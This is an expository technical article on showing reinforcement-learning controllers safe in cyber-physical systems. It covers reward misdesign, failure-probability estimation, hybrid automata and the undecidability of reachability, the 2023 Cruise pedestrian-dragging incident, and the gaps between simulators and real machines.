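# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning controllers in cyber-physical systems

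## Reinforcement-learning controllers and what it means to show them safe

A cyber-physical system is a system in which software and physical processes continuously affect each other. Examples include drones, warehouse robots and cars with driving software. The controller is the part of the software that decides what the machine does next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, starting from equations that describe the machine. Reinforcement learning instead produces a controller by trial and error. An algorithm tries actions, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller to raise the scores. Safety assurance means showing that the resulting system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually present this in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence.

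Reinforcement learning suits machines whose surroundings are hard to describe in equations. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using it in cyber-physical systems. The lack of equations also makes the finished controller hard to check. The paper's worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels, which must reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

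### The control cycle

In each cycle, a digital controller reads the sensors, computes an action, sends the command to the motors and holds that command until the next reading. At 50 cycles a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time, and the controller cannot change the command in response to anything that happens along the way.

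The controller, the machine and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each affects the next state of the others. A slight steering error at one step changes the sensor readings at the next, which in turn changes every later action. Engineers also call the loop a hybrid system, because the software changes in steps while the machine moves continuously.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) sorts learned robot controllers by whether their actions are joint or motor commands, targets for the robot's movement, or longer-lasting instructions. When a conventional controller turns the learned controller's output into motor commands, a safety claim has to cover both controllers.

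### How a policy comes about

Researchers usually describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For a drone, the state would therefore have to include position, velocity, tilt, battery charge and the wind.

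A policy, written π, is the trained function that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. One run of the closed loop from a starting state to an end, simulated or real, is a rollout. The value function gives the discounted reward that a policy collects on average from a given state s:

vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the rollout starts in s]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random in the loop. The goal of training is a policy with high value.

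The controller rarely observes the whole state. The delivery vehicle receives 48 range readings (16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle), and its policy turns them into two wheel speeds.

Training by trial and error on a real vehicle is slow and causes damage, so it normally takes place in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues use an algorithm with two neural networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation, and the actor is the policy. At each step the actor outputs wheel speeds, and the simulator computes the next state and the reward. The algorithm then shifts the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next, and shifts the actor towards actions with higher critic estimates. The vehicle receives a reward for getting closer to the goal, a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone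 and a penalty of 10 for a collision. A training run ends at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps, and the simulator then scatters the objects again. The team initially planned 500 runs.

After training, the engineers freeze the networks, so the policy is a fixed function. Its safety depends on how that function behaves in closed loop with the physical system it controls.

### Why a high reward does not mean a low failure rate

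The average reward puts progress and crashes into one number, so small gains on ordinary trips can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose a fast trip earns 10, a slow trip earns 9 and a crash costs 100. A slow policy crashes once in 100,000 trips, a fast one once in 1,000:

- Slow: 0.99999 × 9 − 0.00001 × 100 ≈ 9.00
- Fast: 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89

Training on this reward favours the fast policy, even though it crashes a hundred times as often as the safer one. The safer policy would score higher only if the crash penalty exceeded about 1,000. Nobody would notice the crashes from the average score either, because a fast policy that never crashed would score 10.00, barely 1% more.

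Published reward functions for driving have had this fault in a severe form. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared three outcomes: arriving, crashing halfway, and leaving the car parked. Write G for the total reward of an outcome. There is then some chance of arrival p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

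With the fast-trip figures above and a score of 0 for a parked car, p is 10/11, so any policy that crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven outscores a car that never moves. Nine of the published reward functions could be compared this way, and seven of them gave a trip that crashes halfway a higher score than a parked car. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 is estimated to, and still outscore a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply. All nine are research designs from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what a manufacturer would use today, but they show how easily competent people get the weights wrong.

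Light penalties have a practical purpose. A policy crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for each crash is large enough, the algorithm learns to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy or raise the penalty in stages to its proper value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that road-vehicle standards, including ISO 26262 and SOTIF, do not help designers find that value, because none defines safety in a form that could be turned into a reward.

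Safe reinforcement learning methods count crashes separately instead of including them in the reward, and training must keep that count below a threshold. This helps, but *SMC-ES* (2026) points out that these methods are not designed to strictly enforce zero violations.

The mismatch also appears in experiments. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, trained a landing controller in a simplified two-dimensional simulation and froze a copy after every million steps. Reward generally rose over training, but the share of safe landings fluctuated. It was 89.8% after two million steps, 78.9% after four million, 94.1% after seven million and 87.2% after eight million. Choosing a controller by training time or reward alone could easily have meant choosing a less safe one.

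### Requirement, failure probability, operational profile

A safety requirement states what must not happen in a rollout, precisely enough that a computer can check a recording of the rollout for violations. In an aviation example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

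The failure probability is the chance that a rollout violates the requirement under stated conditions of use. With policy and machine fixed, what varies from one rollout to the next is the starting position, the gusts, the sensor noise and the behaviour of other people. The operational profile is the probability distribution of those conditions in actual use. Written out,

P(fail) = E[1 if the rollout violates the requirement, 0 if it does not],

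where the average runs over the operational profile. The simplest estimate is the number of failed rollouts divided by the number run. A failure probability also needs a length attached to it, since one crash in 1,000 trips means something different for trips of one kilometre and trips of a hundred.

The same policy has a different failure probability when the profile changes. Imrie and colleagues required the delivery vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A verification team, separate from the developers, ran 500 missions with random starts and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. From random starts, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.8% of missions, collided in 5.4%, and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. From the close starts, the figures were 57.6%, 7.6% and 23.5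 steps, so it missed two of the three requirements.

One set had 27 crashes and the other 19, numbers small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The developers' own 1,000 random missions had already produced a collision rate of about 7.6% without any close starts. The 60.8% figure comes from 500 missions and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true rate could be somewhat below the required 60%.

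### Proof, statistical bound, counterexample

Evidence about a controller comes in three forms, and they support different claims.

A correct safety proof rules out violations in every rollout that a mathematical model of the system allows, however rare the conditions. Whether the result holds for the real machine depends on how well the model fits it. Proofs also become harder to obtain as systems grow, because the analysis has to cover every possible execution. Corso and colleagues note that small neural networks can be verified from their weights, while networks with millions of parameters were generally too large to verify when they wrote.

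A statistical bound is a claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the failure probability is below some figure, given the observed rollouts. As Jiang and Yang remark, 200 safe landings out of 200 support a much stronger claim than ten out of ten, although both records are perfect. One of their controllers landed safely in 95.7% of trials, above the required 95%, but they calculated only a 57% probability that its true success rate met the requirement. Bounding the rate of rare accidents requires far more testing. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) used New York's taxis as a benchmark, with one death or serious injury per 134 million miles. Showing with 60% confidence that an autonomous vehicle matches that rate would take about 123 million test miles without such a crash, assuming that the test miles represent real use and that faults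 occur independently.

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, a single rollout that violates the requirement. Finding one proves that the system can fail, and engineers can use the recording to see where to look for the problem, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. Falsification also tends to focus on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). An unsuccessful search adds some confidence but doesn't prove that the system is safe.

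The kind of evidence that can refute a requirement depends on how it is worded. A single crash disproves "the vehicle never collides" but not "the vehicle collides in at most one mission in ten", which can only be tested by counting collisions over many missions.

### Two meanings of "model-free"

In reinforcement learning, "model-free" describes how a controller is trained. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a controller without learning a model, from model-based methods, which learn a model first and derive the controller from it. The model here is the transition rule of the Markov decision process.

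In safety assessment, "model-free" means that the analyst estimates the failure probability from sampled behaviour alone, without equations for the dynamics. The analyst treats the closed loop as a black box, which can be run and observed but not inspected internally. A simulator contains equations, but an analyst who only runs it and records the outcomes does not use them.

Neither sense implies the other. The delivery vehicle's policy came from model-free training, but the verification team used a model to assess it. They reduced each state to the journey's status, the energy left, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. From 5,000 runs, they estimated how often one reduced state followed another. The program PRISM then calculated a collision probability of 5.8% for the resulting chain of states. This calculation is a kind of proof, but only about the chain. The chain's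 transition probabilities came from a finite sample, and it treats many situations as identical even though they differ in the full simulation, so the 5.8% contains errors that PRISM cannot detect.

Conversely, an engineer can train a policy with a full transition model and then hand it over as a black box. Jiang and Yang's procedure needs only a list of safe and unsafe landings, and they say it applies equally to controllers that involve no learning.

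### Where learned policies are in use

In a 2024 survey of real-world results, Tang and colleagues found reinforcement learning in the walking controllers of commercial four-legged robots and in drones that raced at champion level. In urban driving, it had been tried only in simulation and strictly confined field tests. A year later, Imrie and colleagues still listed the cost and risk of real-world experiments among the main limits on wider use. Their own vehicle existed only in simulation, though they planned a physical robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, lists driverless cars, space exploration and nuclear decommissioning among the areas that already use autonomous systems. It does not specify how many of these systems run a policy from reinforcement learning, and autonomy, as the report uses the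 term, includes hand-written decision rules. The report describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

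## How discrete and continuous states interact

In a hybrid system, the continuous part of the state, such as a drone's height and speed, passes through every intermediate value as it changes, while the discrete part jumps from one value to another. For example, a drone's landing software is in either descent mode or abort mode. The two parts affect each other, because the height helps determine when the software changes mode, and the mode determines how the height changes next. The jumps cause much of the difficulty in estimating how often such a system fails.

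### The hybrid automaton

The usual mathematical description of such a system is the hybrid automaton. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, builds it from these parts:

- Continuous variables, each of them a real number.
- A finite set of modes, which are the possible values of the discrete state.
- A flow for each mode: an equation or inequality for the variables' rates of change.
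- An invariant for each mode: a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in that mode.
- Jumps between modes. Each jump has a guard, the condition that lets it happen, and a reset, the change it makes to the variables.
- An initial condition, which fixes where rollouts can start.

The full state consists of the current mode and the values of the variables. During a rollout, the state flows for a while, jumps instantaneously, and flows again.

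Henzinger's first example is a thermostat whose only variable is the temperature T. With the heater off, T changes at the rate −0.1T, and with the heater on, at 5 − 0.1T. The heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees (the guard, T < 19) and must come on by 18 (the invariant of the "off" mode, T ≥ 18). If the temperature starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, the heater comes on between 0.51 and 1.05 time units later. The automaton does not specify the exact moment, so one starting state has many possible rollouts, and the automaton assigns them no probabilities.

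A failure probability needs those likelihoods. A stochastic hybrid automaton supplies them by adding randomness to the flows, the jumps or the resets. Gusts add noise to a flow, so that vertical speed v follows

dv = (thrust − gravity) dt + σ dW,

where thrust and gravity are accelerations, dW is a small random increment and σ sets its size. A motor fault is a jump that happens at a random time, and a bounce has a random reset if the rebound differs from one landing to the next. If motors fail once per 1,000 flight hours, a 30-second landing has a chance of about 8 in a million of including a fault. The consequences depend on the mode in which the fault occurs.

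### A landing drone

A drone that lands itself on a pad is an example small enough to write out. The numbers are illustrative. Let h be the height of its legs above the pad in metres, v its upward velocity and a the upward acceleration from the rotors. In every mode, h changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a − 9.8. A switch in the foot closes when h is 2 millimetres or less.

The software reads its sensors 50 times a second and can change mode only at a reading.

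| Mode | Rotor acceleration a | Jumps to other modes |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | 8.8, 9.8 or 10.8, as the policy chooses | To Contact if the foot switch is closed; to Go-around if the policy chooses to abort |
| Contact | 0 (rotors idling) | To Motors-off after five closed readings in a row; to Go-around after ten open readings in a row |
| Motors-off | 0 (rotors stopped) | None |
| Go-around | 11.8 | To Descend once h is at least 5 |

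Two more jumps leave the mode unchanged. The first happens every 20 milliseconds, when a clock returns to zero and the variable a takes its new value. The second happens when h reaches 0 while v is negative. The drone then bounces, which resets v to −0.8v. The safety requirement is that the drone never hits anything at more than 2 metres per second.

Even in this toy example, much depends on the mode. If the foot switch sticks closed while the drone is 3 metres up, the software goes to Contact and then, a tenth of a second later, to Motors-off. The drone hits the pad at nearly 8 metres per second, although the equations of motion are the same as in a good landing. Writing the rules for the jumps is often the hard part, and the *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* identifies guards, invariants and resets as the parts of a physical model that can be very complicated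 to define.

### Near misses and near hits

Suppose a parapet runs alongside the pad. Two rollouts can then start from almost identical states, yet only one of them is safe. In the safe rollout, a rotor tip clears the parapet by a millimetre and the drone touches down at 1 metre per second. In the other, the drone starts 2 millimetres further to the left. The blade clips the edge, and the drone tips over, falls the last metre and hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second.

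Where outcomes vary smoothly, an engineer can use one rollout to infer the results of nearby starts. If the impact speed changed by at most 2 metres per second for each metre of starting offset, a landing at 1 metre per second would show that every start within half a metre was also safe. No such limit holds at the parapet, where the impact speed jumps from 1 to 4.4 metres per second however close together the two starts are.

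Safe test landings on both sides of a position don't show that the position itself is safe. A drone 60 centimetres wide will hit a thin aerial if it comes down anywhere in a band about 60 centimetres wide centred on the aerial, so test landings a metre apart can all miss it.

Most jumps do not cause abrupt differences between nearby rollouts. A drone that reaches the pad a few milliseconds early also bounces a few milliseconds early and ends up in nearly the same place. Abrupt differences arise when one rollout barely touches a guard and a nearby one misses it, or when a slight difference determines which of two jumps happens first.

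Counting failed rollouts works whether or not outcomes vary smoothly, but non-smooth outcomes undermine methods that interpolate between rollouts or, like many training algorithms, follow a gradient towards better or worse outcomes. Coogan, Burden and Ratliff, in *Certifiable reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems*, call differentiability key to scaling reinforcement learning to high dimensions, and note that outcomes in cyber-physical systems generally vary non-smoothly with states, parameters and control inputs.

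### Mode sequences

Examining every possible sequence of modes can mean checking a large number of cases. If a system has four modes and can switch from any mode to any other, there are 4 × 3¹⁰ = 236,196 possible sequences with ten switches.

Guards greatly reduce the number of possible mode sequences. The drone has five jumps between different modes, and a rollout that begins in Descend has only 25 possible sequences of ten switches. But the number of modes multiplies when systems interact. Two such drones that share a pad have 16 joint modes, which raises the upper bound for ten switches to 16 × 15¹⁰, or about nine trillion sequences. Each sequence also covers infinitely many rollouts, because the switches can happen at different times.

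Rare sequences are the main difficulty for reliability. Suppose one approach in a hundred ends in a go-around, independently of the others, and the battery runs too low after three go-arounds in a row. That sequence occurs once in a million landings, so a test campaign of 10,000 landings would probably not include it.

### Infinitely many bounces

The bounce rule has an odd consequence. After touching down at 1 metre per second with idling rotors, the drone rebounds at 0.8 metres per second and stays in the air for 0.163 seconds. Each later hop lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the total is

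0.163 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.163 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.82 seconds.

The series has infinitely many terms, so the model has infinitely many bounces within five times the first airtime. This is called Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite run into infinitely many stages. From the eleventh hop onwards, each hop is shorter than the 20 milliseconds between readings, and together these hops take less than a tenth of a second.

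A real drone comes to rest, but the model makes it bounce infinitely many times within 0.82 seconds and has no rule for what happens next. A program that computes one bounce at a time therefore never gets past 0.82 seconds. Modellers usually add a rule, such as setting v to zero when the rebound is slower than 0.05 metres per second, which ends the bouncing at the fourteenth impact. The modeller chooses this cut-off, and it can affect the result if something important depends on the last few bounces.

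Henzinger calls an automaton nonzeno if it can never prevent time from advancing forever, and says that only nonzeno designs can be built. Two nonzeno automata can combine into one that lacks this property, so checking the parts separately isn't enough.

### Events between readings

When the drone touches down at 1 metre per second, its foot switch closes for about 4.5 milliseconds before the drone bounces. The software reads the switch every 20 milliseconds. If the touch is equally likely to come at any point in that cycle, the software misses it more than three times in four and stays in the Descend state although the drone has touched the pad.

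A missed touch can also make the software abort a normal landing. The software switches from Contact to Go-around after ten open readings in a row, because a drone in the air for that long has presumably not landed. The first hop after a normal touchdown lasts only about eight readings. But if the readings miss the brief touch between the first and second hops, the software counts both hops as one, the count reaches ten, and the drone climbs away at full thrust.

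Engineers can fix this fault with a circuit that records any closure since the last reading. But they first have to know the fault exists, and a simulator that checks for contact only at fixed time steps can miss the same touch.

### A question that no algorithm can always answer

Proving that a hybrid automaton is safe requires determining whether any rollout can reach an unsafe state, which is called the reachability problem. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke et al., 1998) identifies the classes of automata for which an algorithm can always solve this problem.

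Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata. "Rectangular" means that each variable's rate of change lies in a range that does not depend on the other variables, and that no condition compares two variables. An example is a water level that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 in the other. "Initialized" means that whenever a discrete jump changes a variable's range of rates, it also gives the variable a new value from a fixed range. A water tank fails this condition because the level stays the same when the valve turns. A clock that runs slightly fast or slow satisfies it because its range of rates never changes.

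For automata that meet both conditions, the algorithm replaces each variable with two that track its lowest and highest possible values. It then turns the result into an automaton whose only variables are perfect clocks. Earlier researchers had already solved reachability for such automata. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton.

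Adding a single stopwatch to an automaton with perfect clocks removes the guarantee. A stopwatch is a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stops and keeps its value. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability for these automata is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. The same is true if the stopwatch is replaced by a variable with any two different rates, or if guards can compare variables and one variable runs at a constant rate other than 1.

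The proof shows that such an automaton can imitate a computer. A two-counter machine has a short program and two counters, which hold whole numbers of any size. Its instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, or go to another line if a counter is not zero. Mitra's lecture slides, *Reachability analysis*, include a seven-line program that multiplies 2 by 3. Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will halt.

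The automaton stores each counter as the value of a clock. A counter at 0 becomes a clock value of 2, a counter at 1 becomes 1, a counter at 2 becomes ½, and in general a counter at n becomes 2^(1−n). Adding one to the counter therefore means halving the clock value. The method is easiest to follow with a helper variable z that can run at rate 1 or rate 2. Time passes in rounds of 4 units, and a clock that reaches 4 goes back to 0. To raise a counter from 1 to 2, the clock c has to go from 1 to ½:

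1. In the first round, z runs at rate 1. The clock c starts at 1, reaches 4 after 3 units and returns to 0. At that moment the automaton sets z to 0 as well. One unit later the round ends, with c and z both at 1.
2. In the second round, z keeps its value of 1 but runs at rate 2, and reaches 8 after 3.5 units. At that moment the automaton sets c to 0. Half a unit later the round ends, with c at ½.

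Using the rates in the opposite order doubles the clock value, which subtracts one from the counter. The clock for the other counter passes through 0 once in each round and returns to its old value. This method requires z to keep its value when its rate changes, which the "initialized" condition forbids.

The last step is to make the program's halting line a mode of the automaton. A rollout can reach that mode only if the program halts. An algorithm that solved reachability for all these automata would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Minsky proved impossible.

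### What undecidability leaves open

Mitra concludes in a set of slides that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of automata. The theorem means that no single procedure can verify safety for every automaton in the class, but it may still be possible to prove or disprove that a particular system is safe.

One of Henzinger's examples is a railway gate. A train travelling at up to 50 metres per second sends a signal 1,000 metres before the gate, which needs 10 seconds to close. He asks how slowly the controller can react if the gate has to be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. The fastest train covers the 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, so the controller has 9.8 seconds to react. The system lies outside the decidable class because the gate's rate of movement changes without a reset and the controller compares a clock with an unknown delay, but simple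 arithmetic is still enough to answer this question.

Software can also handle many such cases. The program HyTech computes the states that an automaton can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, until it finds an unsafe state or no new states appear. For automata with linear constraints, this search eventually finds a violation if there is one. If the system is safe, the search may never stop, and users can't tell while it runs whether it is about to finish.

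A landing also has to end, whereas the theorem concerns rollouts of unlimited length. In the construction above, each addition takes 8 units of time, so a deadline limits how much of the program can run. If a linear automaton can make only a fixed number of jumps, there are finitely many mode sequences, and a computer can check each one by solving linear inequalities. A time limit alone does not limit the number of jumps, since Zeno behaviour allows any number of them in a short time.

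The proof is also open to a physical objection, because it stores numbers as ever smaller differences in a clock's value. With time in seconds, a counter at 40 corresponds to a difference of less than two picoseconds, which noise would wipe out in any real machine. Henzinger considers this objection and reports that the theory does not change significantly when bundles of nearly identical rollouts replace exact ones. Still, a well-designed drone's safety would not depend on picoseconds, and some algorithms succeed in every robust case, meaning every case where a tiny change to the system would not alter the answer.

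The landing drone lies well outside the decidable class. Its height changes at a rate that depends on another variable, its speed keeps its value when the thrust changes, and a neural network picks the thrust. For systems like this, analysts usually compute a set that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the model is safe.

### Switching inside the policy

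The automaton's table lists five jumps between modes, but the policy adds other switches. In Descend, the network scores four actions (sink, hover, brake and abort), and the software takes the one with the highest score. Where the two highest scores are equal, a tiny change in the observation can change the action. The observations where this happens form boundaries that work as guards, although no engineer wrote them. The network's weights determine where these boundaries lie, so training moves them.

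How much a switch matters depends on the actions on either side. Suppose the scores for sinking and braking are equal when the drone descends at 1.5 metres per second, so that it sinks at 1.49 and brakes at 1.51. The two commands differ by 2 metres per second squared, which changes the speed by only 4 centimetres per second after one cycle, and the policy can correct this at the next reading. A boundary between sinking and aborting is more serious, because the software leaves Descend and the drone flies up to 5 metres before it tries again.

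Near a boundary, the policy may also alternate between two actions at every reading. It can switch at most 50 times a second, so it cannot cause Zeno behaviour by itself. There are still many possible command sequences. A 30-second descent contains 1,500 readings, and with three thrust settings at each, there are 3¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences.

Policies that output a number directly avoid jumps in the command. Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle has a policy of this type. The most common kind of network still consists of many linear pieces, because each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. The pieces meet at their borders, so the command changes slope there without jumping, but a proof may have to deal with many pieces separately.

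### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a wrong discrete judgement by driving software added to a pedestrian's injuries in San Francisco. A human driver in a Nissan had hit the woman and thrown her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked but still hit her.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how the software chose whether to pull over out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as lateral, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it.

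Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the events and published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, and Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

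Exponent found that the root cause of this movement was the software's false detection of a side collision. The software's inaccurate record of the woman's position contributed to this error. Recognising her more reliably as a pedestrian would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated all non-vehicles the same way. A map error also contributed to the movement. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but the software did not accept the position because the map mislabelled the lane's edge. Cruise said its internal analysis agreed with these findings.

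Another change of mode ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. At 5.8 seconds after the impact, this mismatch put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop. The car stopped three seconds later. The software had briefly detected her legs, but it never classified or tracked them.

The recall report does not explain how Cruise built the collision-detection software or mention reinforcement learning, so the case is evidence about discrete decisions in driving software generally. The account also comes largely from the company's side. Exponent had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and its analysis appeared as an appendix to a law firm's report. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM.

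Cruise took about three weeks to work out from driving data and simulations when the fault could recur, partly because the circumstances were so rare. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the US road-safety regulator, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians in the data it reviewed. Only five involved a collision, so the software had rarely needed to select an action after hitting a person. When NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

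## Why the controlled system is hard to write down as equations

The landing drone in the previous section followed a one-line equation, in which upward acceleration equals the rotors' acceleration a minus 9.8. *Episodic Koopman Learning of Nonlinear Robot Dynamics* (2020) starts from the same kind of model, with height and vertical speed as the only variables, then corrects it with flight data because a real drone behaves differently near the ground.

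### What the equations leave out

Near the ground, the air that the rotors push down creates extra lift. In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) mounted a four-rotor drone on a force sensor above an adjustable board. Thrust at a given rotor speed changed by around 30% between open air and the board. If the landing drone gained that much, its "sink" command of 8.8 metres per second squared would produce 11.4, more than gravity, and the drone would accelerate upwards. The effect depends heavily on the vehicle. For a palm-sized drone, *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) calculates extra lift of only 0.65% to 8.6% of the drone's weight at heights of 2 to 7 centimetres.

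Drones also disturb each other. In *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025) mounted one 27-gram drone 13 centimetres above another. The lower drone's thrust fell to 65% of what it needs to hover, and fully recovered only when the drones were about 60 centimetres apart. The force also fluctuated, so subtracting a fixed amount of thrust would not reproduce the effect.

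For a car, the most important missing number is often the friction coefficient μ, the largest horizontal force a tyre can produce divided by the load on it. *muSync-GS* (2026), a system that generates driving videos of hazardous weather, uses 0.82 for dry road, 0.34 for flooded road and 0.24 for fresh snow. The snow value agrees with controlled tests, which gave 0.20 to 0.25. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), so a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop on the dry road, 60 on the flooded one and 85 on snow. The car cannot easily measure μ in advance, because sensor data contain little information about it until the tyre reaches the limit of its grip (Ojala, 2026, *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*).

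Machines also change with use. *ReDex* (2026), a method for correcting robot-hand policies trained in simulation, lists hardware degradation among the differences between simulation and reality. A drone can change even within a single flight, because its battery's voltage falls as it drains. Kiran and colleagues avoided this by powering their drones through a cable at a constant 4 volts. If wear or a low battery cuts the landing drone's thrust by 5%, the "hover" command leaves it accelerating downwards at 0.49 metres per second squared. After two seconds it is sinking about 1 metre per second faster than the equation predicts, which is half the impact speed the safety requirement allows.

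Computation or network delays make a command take effect later than it does in the model. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The released test software paired each state with a motor command from one 20-millisecond cycle too early, which raised the error in predicting the next state by 55% (95% interval 26% to 93%). The cause was a programming mistake, but a late message on a real robot would create the same mismatch between command and motion.

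Perception errors are hard to model because their size and their consequences both depend on the scene. Glass, water and grass reflect a height sensor's signal differently, and the same error matters more near a surface. *Autonomous Close-Proximity Photovoltaic Panel Coating Using a Quadcopter* (2025) describes a drone that reduces its thrust near a solar panel by the fraction ρ(r/4h)², where r is the rotor radius, h is the height above the panel and ρ is a constant found by experiment. If r is 10 centimetres and ρ is 1, a drone that is 5 centimetres above the panel but measures 4 centimetres reduces its thrust by 39% instead of 25%. At 20 centimetres, the same 1-centimetre error changes the reduction by less than 0.2 percentage points.

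Other people are hard to model because they make decisions. Simple equations describe how a pedestrian moves once walking, but not whether the pedestrian will step into the road. Modellers often specify a range of possible behaviour instead of modelling the decision. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives a cruise-control example that represents the driver ahead by a minimum and a maximum acceleration and varies both.

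### Parameters, equations, probabilities and modes

These gaps need different remedies. The friction of a stretch of road, for example, is an unknown parameter in an equation that already has the right form, so a measurement can supply it.

The standard equation for rotor drag, which makes drag proportional to the square root of thrust, is wrong near the ground. A drone needs less thrust to hover near the ground, so by this equation its drag at 10 centimetres should be 95% of its drag at 2 metres. Yang and colleagues measured about 60% and could not explain the difference. No single coefficient makes the equation right at both heights, so they proposed measuring drag at several heights and interpolating.

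Sometimes an engineer knows everything that can happen but not how often. For example, a pedestrian either stays on the pavement or crosses the road. A proof that covers both cases doesn't require the probability of crossing, but the system's probability of failure depends on how often people cross.

A model can also lack a mode because nobody thought of the situation. Cruise's software, for example, had no separate response for a collision that left somebody under the car. Widening a parameter's range, for instance to allow for icier roads, does not add the missing mode.

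### How small errors add up

A model that is accurate for one control cycle can still be badly wrong after a hundred. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most e, and any existing error grows by at most a factor L per step. If D is the distance between the predicted and the true state, then

D after the next step ≤ L × (D now) + e.

Starting from D = 0, the bound after one step is e, after two steps e(1 + L), and after T steps

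e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If e is 1 millimetre and T is 100, which is two seconds at 50 cycles a second, the bound is about 2.6 metres when L = 1.05. When L = 1, the errors add up to 10 centimetres. When L = 0.95, the system damps the errors and the bound is 2 centimetres.

Singh's experiments show that one-step accuracy can be misleading. They compared networks trained to predict only the next state from recorded data with networks trained to predict eight steps ahead, using their own predictions as inputs. The one-step networks had 14% less error than the eight-step networks at the first step, but 2.6 times as much after two seconds and 5.4 times as much after 7.4 seconds. The one-step networks amplified small disturbances at an average rate of 0.61 per second (L = 1.012), while the eight-step networks damped them at 0.43 per second (L = 0.991). Even with eight-step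 training, the network misplaced the robot by 51 centimetres over a 1.5-metre walk, compared with 45 centimetres when the robot was assumed to keep its last measured velocity.

Prediction accuracy depends on more than how fast a network amplifies disturbances. The network released by the system's original developers amplified them at 0.70 per second and still predicted well. It had about 750 times as much training data, which may have included the test recordings.

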